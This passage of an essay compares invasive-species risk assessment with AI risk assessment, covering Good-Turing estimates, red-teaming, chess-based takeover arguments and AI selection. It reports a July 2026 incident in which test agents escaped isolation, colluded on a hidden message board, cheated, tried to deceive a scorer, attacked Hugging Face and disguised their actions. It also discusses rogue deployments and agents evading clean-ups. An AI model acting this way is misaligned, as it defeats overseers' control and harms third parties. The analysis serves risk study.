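The largest gap may be in data on impact. Researchers have documented ecological effects for only about 10 percent of non-native species. Some of the rest are presumably harmless, but nobody knows how many.

Biologists also make the opposite error of mistaking a long-established species for a recent arrival. They first thought that a microbe that kills New Zealand's kauri trees had arrived recently, but genetic evidence later suggested that it had been there since before European settlement. Sun and colleagues also give no estimate of the combined size of the six gaps. An assessor can use their scheme, like a taxonomy of an AI system's properties, as a reminder of where to look, but not to estimate the size of "everything else".

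### Asking experts what will come next

In horizon scanning, a group of experts tries to fill the list in advance. They propose threats that have not yet arrived, score them, and argue until they agree on a ranking. Helen Roy and colleagues organised a horizon scan for Great Britain and described it in *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity in Great Britain* (2014).

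The experts first worked in five groups, covering plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species. Each group ranked species by how likely they were to arrive, establish themselves and harm native wildlife. The groups then met to merge their lists, and each had to defend its scores to specialists in other fields. The experts considered 591 species and rated 93 as at least a medium risk, including 30 as high risk. The quagga mussel received the maximum score on all three counts, and the experts unanimously ranked it first.

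It turned up in a river west of London in October 2014. The Asian hornet, a honeybee predator also on the list, appeared in Gloucestershire in 2016.

These correct forecasts are impressive, but they were among the easier ones to make. The mussel had already spread through the Great Lakes and into the Netherlands, and the hornet had been in France for about a decade. Experts can forecast such species well by watching neighbouring countries. Forecasting the hornet's arrival in France, before it had invaded anywhere in Europe, would have been a much better test of whether experts can anticipate a species with no record nearby.

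Two named successes also don't give a success rate. Calculating one would require knowing what share of the 93 listed species arrived and what share of the harmful arrivals were on the list. Only the second figure measures how complete the list was, and it is harder to obtain because harm can take decades to appear and naturalists look hardest for species they have been warned about. A listed species may fail to arrive because the forecast was wrong or because the warning worked.

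A scan can still be worth the effort because it costs little compared with an eradication campaign and pools knowledge that no single assessor has. But the experts face the same difficulty as the mechanics with the pruned tree, because they can score only what one of them thinks of.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians have a way to estimate how often something new will turn up without having to imagine what it might be. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on German naval codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Sort the cases seen so far into kinds, and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. Then

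chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all cases

We can see why this works by treating each past case in turn as the last to arrive. It would have been a surprise only if no other case was of its kind, so the share of cases that would have been surprises is the number of kinds seen only once divided by the total number of cases.

The algebra gives nearly the same answer. If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and there have been *N* independent cases, the expected chance that the next one is new is

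Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ

The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by *N*, is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The exponents in the two expressions differ only by one, which hardly matters when *N* is large. The estimate doesn't require knowing the individual probabilities, or even how many kinds there are.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a regulator has collected 200 incidents involving AI agents and sorted them by their route to harm.

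| Times a route has occurred | Routes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 18 | 18 |
| Twice | 12 | 24 |
| Three to nine | 10 | 50 |
| Ten or more | 5 | 108 |
| **Total** | **45** | **200** |

The estimated chance that the next incident will happen by a route not among the 45 is 18/200, or 9 percent. A standard formula for the margin of error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 15 percent. At 9 percent, the chance of at least one new route in the next ten incidents is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 percent.

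The regulator could not learn from this estimate how many routes are missing from the list or how bad a new one would be. Nine percent could mean nine unseen routes that each account for 1 percent of incidents, or 9,000 much rarer ones. A catastrophic route that accounts for one incident in 10,000 adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the total, so even a very low estimate would not rule it out.

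The estimate also depends on how finely the regulator sorts the cases. If the regulator merged similar routes until only six had occurred once, the estimate would fall to 3 percent even though the actual risk had not changed. The estimate also covers only recorded incidents, so it misses harm that nobody notices or that people blame on something else. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem for invasions.

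The method works best when cases are plentiful and easy to classify. Marcel Böhme applied it to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). Testers often use a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program millions of partly random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught by a biologist, and each path it takes through the code as a species. If 10 million inputs have produced 50 paths seen only once, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of finding a new path. If no input has caused a crash, and any crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input causes one is at most about 5 in a million.

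This lets testers stop when the chance of a discovery is too low to justify another day of computing, and report how much risk remains instead of only saying that they found nothing.

### When the source of the cases changes

The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them, so they get better at finding errors as a campaign goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and two colleagues, 2021) found that the ordinary estimates were systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer relying on them might need to run the test many times longer than planned to bring the risk down to the intended level.

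Similarly, the share of newly arriving species that had never been recorded outside their native range stayed high because trade brought in species from new regions. If trade had kept drawing on the same pool of species, that share should have fallen steadily as biologists recorded more of the pool.

For AI the source changes with every new generation of models. Suppose that half of next year's incidents come from older agents like those in the regulator's table, and half from a new kind of agent whose incidents follow an unlisted route 60 percent of the time. The chance that the next incident is by a new route is then

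0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 60% = 34.5%

The table supplies the 9 percent but not the 60 percent, which accounts for most of the answer. A regulator could still use the method as a warning sign. If new routes turn up much more often than the estimate implied, the source of the incidents has probably changed, and older figures deserve less trust.

### What AI developers promise to look for

Developers publish the harms they test for, and researchers at SaferAI, an outside organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, have checked how far developers commit to look for other harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

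Total scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median score for identifying risks was 16 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for finding other risks.

A low score does not prove that a company never looks. Stelling and colleagues assessed published promises, which may differ from practice, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since. But a company could have scored 47 percent for identifying risks, about three times the median, by copying the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

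The practice they looked for is *open-ended red-teaming*. In ordinary red-teaming, testers try to make a system do a particular bad thing, such as help with a weapon, which can show that a listed danger is real. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore what the system does without a specified target, follow up whatever seems odd, and report dangers that may not fit any existing category, so they can add to the list.

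It can also help estimate how much is still missing. Ecologists count animals by trapping some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two red teams that work separately can compare their findings in the same way. If one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists, then

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Between them the teams have found 30 problems, so about 30 remain. A large overlap would suggest that they had found nearly everything.

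That conclusion holds only if the teams search independently and each problem is about equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training and tools will tend to find the same problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the teams had shared ten problems instead of five, the formula would have given a total of 30, and they would have found 25 of them. Hiring a second team with a different background would therefore improve both the search and the estimate. But neither team can report a problem it doesn't recognise as one, and OpenAI had that difficulty in 2026.

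### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

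No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to pass their tests, some of which may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check their methods, so hundreds of them tried to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

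OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents had the answers they needed before the attack began, and the attack did not improve their scores. Someone listing routes to harm by asking what an agent stood to gain would have had little reason to include this one.

There had been signs since late May, when, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why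 it mattered. The agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

Somebody had therefore observed the crucial behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but OpenAI did not understand what it meant. The staff who dealt with the outage treated it as a familiar problem, a security fault in shared software, and fixed that. This resembles one explanation for the fault-tree results, that people file a missing cause under a branch they already have. Better monitoring and reporting might have brought the two observations together, but somebody would still have had to see why agents leaving notes for one another was dangerous.

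### What was a surprise, and to whom

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra had thought about such risks for years, and afterwards listed five things that had surprised her. Some of what happened had appeared in earlier threat models.

| | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found | Had anyone named it before? |
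|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had broken out separately | About 1,200 agents in contact, and 700 in the attack | Partly, as small groups of agents acting without permission |
| Messages | Agents had left occasional notes, or come across one another's files | Several active channels, including the main board | Yes, as collusion between AI systems |
| Goal | Agents wanted to steal the answers | Most wanted to deceive or tamper with the scorer | Yes, as cheating to get a higher score |
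| Helping others | Nothing in particular | Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group | Apparently not |
| Covering up | Agents had not yet done this in sophisticated ways | About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small-scale disguised actions | Yes, as a tendency to deceive |

The closest earlier warning came from METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which considered whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not yet make them hard to remove. METR based this judgment on a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI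 models are already misbehaving* says the *Frontier Risk Report* also raised the possibility of collusion.

That was a good forecast in general terms, published about two months before the attack. The match is not exact, because OpenAI had started all of these agents itself and knew they were running, but did not know what the agents were doing.

Cheating had been on the list even longer. OpenAI cites a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same rewards instead of finishing the race. Breaking into computers was also a known risk, since OpenAI's framework had a threshold for it.

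Most of the elements, then, were on somebody's list, but the route that combined them was not, partly because a list has many more possible combinations than items. A list of 12 dangerous behaviours contains 66 pairs, 220 sets of three and 495 sets of four. The agents combined at least four behaviours: cheating, forbidden communication, breaking into other systems and disguising their actions. Whether the incident counts as a new kind in the Good-Turing sense depends on whether one counts behaviours or complete routes. The complete route was new, but the incident adds perhaps one behaviour to the list, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results.

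Axios reports that in the weeks afterwards, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed most of this behaviour. The agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, and their messages changed one another's behaviour. One agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part, so a tester who watched only one agent might have been reassured.

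Incidents from customers' ordinary use would also have been a poor basis for estimating the risk of the attack, because it happened in tests that OpenAI ran without the safeguards it applies to its products. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

The investigators learned the details through open-ended reading after the fact. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". They found the attempts to manipulate transcripts only on their second-to-last day. The disguised actions they saw were small, but some activity was missing from their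 data and their work covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, so they may not have found everything that belongs on the list.

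## Predicting the harm without predicting the route

In May 2026 METR warned that agents inside AI companies could start small rogue deployments, without saying how one would unfold. Such a forecast is possible only if the outcome is easier to predict than the steps. In the standard example, spectators at a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner can be almost certain who will win, although they cannot predict the moves.

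Chess federations put numbers on this with the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. The formula uses only a summary of each player's past results and nothing about openings or tactics.

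### From chess to superintelligence

In two 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an argument about AI on the case of a player facing a stronger opponent. A player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent could play those moves and be just as strong. The weaker player should therefore expect some surprising moves, but can still predict that the stronger player will win.

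In another of Yudkowsky's examples from that year, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the destination but not the turns.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would win against humanity, but hard to predict how. The book describes one route in detail as an illustration, not a prediction.

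The comparison with chess holds only if the AI's aims conflict with people's, its advantage is large, and ability decides the contest.

Superior ability implies only that an agent will probably get what it is after. The rules of chess guarantee that the players' aims conflict, but nothing guarantees a conflict in the airport example, where a skilled driver who wanted to go somewhere else would get there just as reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that developers have little control over what an AI ends up wanting, and that almost any aim, pursued far enough, would use up things that people need. Chess ratings provide no evidence for either claim. If the chance of a serious conflict were 10 percent and the chance of losing it were 99 percent, the overall risk would be 9.9 percent, and nearly all the uncertainty would be about the 10 percent.

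The size of the advantage is also much easier to measure in chess. Two players who have never met can be compared through common opponents, but no AI system has a record of contests against governments. Most benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, not how well it does against people trying to stop it. Perplexity could rank models, but it would not place human institutions on the same scale. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by making a large advantage part of the definition of superintelligence, but anyone assessing an actual model has to measure how large its advantage is.

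Ability also matters less in some contests than in others. At noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, however much cleverer one of them is. Chance has a similar effect. If a coin toss settled 80 percent of games and chess skill the rest, the player with the 800-point lead would score

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

A head start can also offset ability. If the weaker player began with extra pieces worth 600 rating points, the stronger one's expected score would fall to 76 percent. People would have a large head start in a conflict with an AI system, since they own the power stations and the computers it runs on, but nobody knows how many points that is worth.

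### Objections from Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on such an outcome. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate one. The first is to count how often something happens in a *reference class* of similar cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. The second, which is sometimes possible, is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. If neither method is available, people can ask forecasters for their judgement.

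Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI can rest only on judgement, and that nobody can check a forecaster's record on events so rare. They consider animal extinctions as a possible reference class, but conclude that these provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 percent.

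Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) challenges the comparison with chess. Computers far surpass people at chess because human limits, such as slow calculation, matter so much in the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. In forecasting world events, for example, much of the error is unavoidable for anyone, so extra ability helps little, as in the games settled by a coin toss. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which depends on what the surrounding institutions allow a system to do.

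In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) concede that AI is transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers (chess is an extreme case) and on open-ended tasks. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would help against many routes to harm, including ones no one has listed.

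One reply to the first objection is that the chess argument is conditional. It is about what would happen if a far more capable system with conflicting aims existed, and a person can accept it without an estimate of how likely such a system is. The lack of a reliable estimate also does not settle what to do, because somebody still has to bear the burden of proof, as with an unknown plant.

The point about institutions is strongest for uses of AI that people choose. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but an agent looking for a way into a network does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only flaws in its software. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI gets around institutions by acquiring money and human helpers. Still, defeating a society that can disconnect machines, freeze bank accounts and arrest accomplices would be much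 harder than breaking into one company.

The objections are therefore strong against a precise probability of catastrophe but weaker against the conditional claim. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much ability determines the outcome outside a game. Ecologists have some evidence on a smaller version of that question, because they have tried to predict how much damage an invader will do by measuring what it can do.

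### Measuring a predator's appetite

The measurement is the *functional response*, the rate at which one animal eats at different densities of food. Researchers put a predator in a tank with a known number of prey, count how many it eats, often over less than a day, and repeat the test with more prey and with fewer. The ecologist C. S. Holling described the most common result in 1959:

*F* = *aD* / (1 + *ahD*)

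Here *F* is the number of prey one predator eats per day and *D* is the density of prey. The attack rate, *a*, is the volume of water the predator clears of prey per day when prey are scarce. The handling time, *h*, is how long it takes to catch, eat and digest one prey animal. If *a* is 2 cubic metres a day and *h* is a twentieth of a day, the predator eats 1.8 prey a day when there is one per cubic metre, 10 when there are ten, and 18 when there are a hundred. It can never eat more than 1/*h*, or 20, a day, because handling that many would take the whole day.

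A greedy predator may do little damage if it is rare. Dick, Laverty and colleagues (2017), in *Invader Relative Impact Potential*, therefore multiplied feeding rate by abundance and compared the invader with a native species that eats the same food:

relative impact potential = (invader's maximum feeding rate / native's) × (invader's abundance / native's)

A result above 1 is a prediction that the invader will do more damage to its prey than the native already does.

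One of their examples is *Gammarus pulex*, a small freshwater crustacean that has replaced a native relative, *Gammarus duebeni celticus*, in parts of Northern Ireland. With mayfly nymphs as prey, the invader's maximum feeding rate was 17.76 and the native's 12.96. At neighbouring sites on the River Lissan, the invader's density was 136 and the native's 17. The relative impact potential is

(17.76 / 12.96) × (136 / 17) = 1.37 × 8 = 10.96

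With blackfly larvae as prey, it is 13.94. Both kinds of insect declined dramatically after the invasion, so the prediction was right. But the measurements vary a good deal. When Dick and colleagues allowed for this in the mayfly example, the result was almost certainly above 1, but its 80 percent interval ran from about 4 to 45.

Most of the 10.96 comes from abundance, which the researchers measured at a site the invader had long occupied. Nobody could have made that measurement before the invasion. For a species that has not yet arrived, Dick and colleagues suggest using its density in its native range, though they expect that figure to be somewhat too low.

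### How well the measure works

Dick and colleagues collected 22 pairs of invaders and natives. The invader had the higher feeding rate in 18 of them, and the relative impact potential was above 1 in all 22. Dick and colleagues describe this as 100 percent predictive power, but all 22 invaders were already known to be damaging, so a test that flagged every species would have scored the same. The result measures how often the method detects a harmful invader, but not how often it flags a harmless one. They acknowledge this and call for studies of benign species.

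There is better evidence that the measure can rank harmful invaders. In each of seven pairwise comparisons, the more damaging invader had the higher score. Across 12 species, the logarithm of the score accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in one independent rating of impact and 60 percent in another. The round goby, the fish involved in the botulism deaths in the Great Lakes, ranked highest, while the Chinese mitten crab ranked lowest on all three measures.

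Few studies have included an alien species that does little damage. *Comparative Functional Responses Predict the Invasiveness and Ecological Impacts of Alien Herbivorous Snails* compared one native snail with two alien snails that differ in how much harm they do. The results fitted the theory, but the researchers say that three species are too few to test it fully.

Vonesh, McCoy and colleagues (2017), in *Functional responses can't unify invasion ecology*, explain why the missing harmless species matter. One species in any pair will eat faster than the other, so a harmless newcomer would be the faster eater about half the time by chance. Suppose feeding rate alone flags 82 percent of harmful species, as in 18 of the 22 pairs, and 50 percent of harmless ones. If 10 percent of candidates are harmful, only about 15 percent of the flagged species would be harmful, which is barely better than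 the 10 percent expected from picking candidates at random.

They also object that a fast eater does not necessarily leave less prey in the long run, because that depends on how well the predator turns food into offspring and how quickly it dies. In a standard model with one predator and one prey, the predator population stops changing when the density of prey is

*D** = *m* / [*a*(*b* − *mh*)]

where *m* is the predator's death rate and *b* is the number of new predators per prey eaten. Suppose that a native has *a* = 1, *h* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, so that prey settle at a density of 0.53. An invader with an attack rate half as high again, but only half as good at turning food into offspring, leaves prey at 0.74. The invader eats faster at every density and yet leaves about 40 percent more prey. Multiplying by abundance, as Dick and colleagues do, partly deals with this objection,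 but only if the abundance is known.

A feeding rate can also differ between places. *Functional response predicts invasiveness but not trophic impact* (Courtois, Souques and colleagues, 2026) compared 269 functional responses from 45 kinds of freshwater fish, 22 of them invasive. Invasive fish caught in their native range had higher attack rates and shorter handling times than non-invasive fish. Those caught in their invaded range ate at about the same rate as non-invasive fish. The researchers had expected the opposite, because prey in a new region often fail to recognise an unfamiliar predator.

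This is encouraging for predicting which fish will become invasive, since an assessor has to test a new species in its native range anyway, but discouraging for predicting harm, because the feeding rate measured there may not last. The paper's title slightly overstates the results. Courtois and colleagues compared feeding rates but did not measure effects on prey in the wild, where an abundant invader can do great damage even with an ordinary feeding rate. Only three of the species had been tested in both ranges, and one had a single measurement from its invaded range.

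### The snake that nobody suspected

The harm done by the brown treesnake would have been hard to predict from any measure of its appetite. Its reproduction was unremarkable, with small clutches of eggs, according to *The disappearance of Guam's wildlife* (1997). A snake may eat only once every few days, but at 100 snakes per hectare, one meal every five days comes to 20 animals per hectare per day. An assessor who assumed an ordinary density for large snakes, about two per hectare, would have underestimated the total by a factor of 50.

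Even a correct count of what the snakes ate would have missed some of the birds they killed. Virginia Tech (2024) reports that a team in the Mariana Islands fitted radio transmitters to about 400 young Såli, a local starling, and found that snakes left about half of the birds they killed uneaten. The snakes often attacked birds too large to swallow.

The simple model with one prey species would also have been misleading, because its predators starve as their prey becomes scarce, which gives the last prey some protection. Savidge pointed out that the snakes on Guam could live on small lizards, which remained plentiful, while they wiped out the birds. Fritts and Rodda (1998) report in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems* that by 1990 most forested areas had only three native vertebrates left, all small lizards. They found some support for the idea that the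 losses were so severe because the prey had not evolved alongside such a predator.

Vonesh and colleagues use the snake as an example of an invader whose relative impact potential nobody can calculate because it has no native counterpart. Dick and colleagues sensibly answer that the lack of a counterpart is itself a warning, since the most damaging invaders are often unlike anything already present. That rule would have flagged the snake in 1949 without anyone having to work out what it would do.

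Guam's birds were clearly disappearing long before people accepted the cause. According to *And will birds sing?*, Kennedy's biography of Julie Savidge, biologists were hearing fewer birds in the island's forests by the 1960s. When Savidge began her doctoral research there in the early 1980s, most experts were convinced that a disease was responsible, as avian malaria had been in Hawaii, although they had no evidence of one. She was funded to study disease, and her supervisor at Guam's wildlife agency at first told her to look into other causes in her own time.

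Savidge surveyed local people with a questionnaire, which she published in the newspaper and a colleague took door to door. Many of the 300 replies complained of a snake that raided chicken and pigeon coops at night. Snakes were also the only predators on Guam absent from nearby islands where birds were doing well.

When Savidge presented this evidence to ornithologists in New York in 1983, few believed it. An expert on Pacific birds objected that he had never seen a snake on Guam, and Savidge asked whether he had been out at night. The governor of Guam told her that snakes were not to blame and that she should investigate pesticides. After she published her results in 1987, some scientists accepted that the snake had contributed but still suspected an undiscovered disease or chemical.

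For about 20 years, it was possible to predict the harm on Guam without knowing the route, because anyone could extend the trend and forecast that the birds would disappear. Forests where Savidge had worked in 1981 were silent when she returned the next year. But biologists could not tell from the forecast what to do. They spent scarce time and money looking for a disease, when trapping snakes or fencing them out might have saved some of the birds. The snake wiped out or seriously reduced most of the island's 25 resident bird species, according to *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003).

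### Why harm is harder to predict than establishment

Ecologists have had more success at predicting where a species can live. Strubbe, Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic models project bird invasions with accuracy*, studied 20 mostly tropical and subtropical birds introduced to Europe. They used body mass, metabolic rate, feather insulation and similar traits to calculate where each bird could keep warm enough to survive. The model correctly identified 79 percent of the places where the birds now live and 73 percent of the places where they are absent. Allowing for differences between individuals raised the first figure to 96 percent but cut the second to 36 percent. Some of the apparent errors in the second figure may be places where the birds could live but have yet to reach.

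Establishment also depends on what else lives in an area, which is harder to model. Romanuk, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting invasion success in complex ecological networks*, simulated more than 11,000 attempts by animals to invade computer-generated food webs. They correctly predicted success or failure in 76.5 percent of cases, using only what was known at the time of introduction. Always predicting failure would have been correct in 53 percent of cases. However, the researchers knew exactly which species ate which, and nobody has that information for a real forest.

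Predicting harm requires all of this and more. The oldest formula for an invader's impact multiplies the size of its range, its abundance and the effect of each individual, so errors in the three multiply too. Haubrock and colleagues add that the formula ignores interactions between species, and that the effect of one individual has no standard definition and changes with the surroundings. Whether a snake will destroy an island's birds, for example, depends partly on the lizards there, unlike a bird's ability to keep warm at 5°C, which depends mostly on the bird itself.

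Harm can also appear long after a species has established itself. When researchers examined how the loss of Guam's birds was affecting its trees, most of the birds had been gone for about 30 years. One of the researchers told Future Earth that the full impact was still unfolding.

Researchers therefore have little to test their predictions against. About 10 percent of alien species have documented ecological impacts (Bacher and colleagues 2025, cited by Sun and colleagues), and these species are not a random sample, because scientists mostly study species that cause trouble. Good evidence of harm usually requires an experiment, long-term data or a comparison of the same place before and after the invasion, and results from one region may not apply in another. These limits help explain why, as Vonesh and colleagues argue, invasion history remains the more practical guide for species that have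 one.

### What this means for the chess argument

The fish data support part of the argument. Animals that ate faster at home were more likely to be invasive elsewhere, so a general measure of ability helped predict success in unfamiliar surroundings. But ability was a poor predictor of the amount of damage without information on abundance, alternative prey and the defences of native species, because the outcome also depends on the environment. For an AI agent, the comparable questions are how many copies are running, what they have access to and how well the systems around them are defended.

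The evidence from ecology does not show what would happen if the gap in ability were much larger. The invading crustacean ate 1.37 times as fast as the native, which is more like a small lead in chess rating, where the result of a single game is in doubt, than a lead of 800 points. The nearest ecological equivalent to a very large lead is a predator that the local animals have no defence against. On Guam, such a predator defeated the local animals about as completely as the argument would lead one to expect. But many other introduced predators have done much less damage, and choosing Guam as the reference class would assume the conclusion. Neither the ecological cases nor chess ratings provide evidence about a contest in which one side can study the other's assessment and adapt to it.

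The snake also suggests that an agent can be dangerous without being hostile. It needed to eat and had no aim concerning the birds' survival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that AI would destroy people as a side effect of pursuing something else. A test only for hostility could therefore miss a system whose ordinary goals were harmful at scale.

On Guam, ornithologists rejected the snake as the cause partly because they could not imagine a snake doing so much damage. Their mistake shows the risk of dismissing a danger because its route seems implausible. A developer that cannot imagine how very capable agents would get past its controls could still reasonably forecast that some group of them will, and could limit their numbers and access on that basis. Its staff would still need to know the route to decide which control to repair first.

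## Where AI agents differ from invading species

Press coverage has compared AI to invading species, as in the TechRadar headline *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. The paper behind that headline is mostly about evolution. It considers which kinds of AI system would become common after many rounds of copying and selection, whereas an invasion biologist usually considers what one species will do in one new place. The evolutionary argument still matters for screening, because an assessment is less useful if the system keeps changing after it is assessed.

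### Selection among AI agents

Natural selection requires individuals that vary, copies that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many copies each individual leaves. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents would meet all three conditions, because companies run many different agents, build new ones from old ones and drop those that perform badly.

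Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and avoid being switched off, even if some developers build safe ones. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Like the chess argument, this argument predicts a general outcome without specifying the steps that lead to it.

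In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the prediction depends on who controls the copying. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems to copy and what counts as success. In "ecosystem" scenarios, systems copy themselves in an open environment and control erodes. Experiments with self-copying programs suggest that cheating, parasitism and deception then appear even in very simple systems, so the danger could come well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

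The announcement also warns that imperfect control favours whatever can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This can happen quickly. Suppose one self-copying program in 1,000 can evade a clean-up that removes 90 percent of the others, and all the survivors then multiply at the same rate. Each clean-up raises the odds that a program is an evader tenfold, so evaders make up 1 percent of the population after one clean-up, half after three and 91 percent after four. But if the population is small enough to contain no evaders, repeated clean-ups may eliminate it.

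### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that selection need not favour selfishness when people do the selecting. Dog breeders often kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them, and many breeds are docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich consider an organism domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild.

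They accept that domesticated AI systems could be unsafe, because an army could breed them to be lethal. They also agree that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went *feral*, copying themselves and competing without human supervision. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species go feral, notes that many animals and plants have done so, even though domestication can leave them less able to thrive in nature. The Australian weed questionnaire likewise gives a domesticated plant a lower risk score but does not pass it automatically.

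Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals gives false reassurance. They argue that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. Chess computers are weak evidence about agents, because they can only choose moves, while an agent with a network connection can act on other computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were domesticated by Boudry's standard, since OpenAI had started all of them.

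Boudry also quotes their objection that nobody controls copying centrally once outsiders can download a model. A platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs in different directions, and argues that varied aims make one dangerous type less likely to take over. This is a fair point about a single type, but more varied breeding also produces more kinds of agent, any of which might be harmful.

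Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?* but says that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. However, a developer may run millions of copies of a faulty model at once, far more than the litter of puppies affected by a breeder's mistake.

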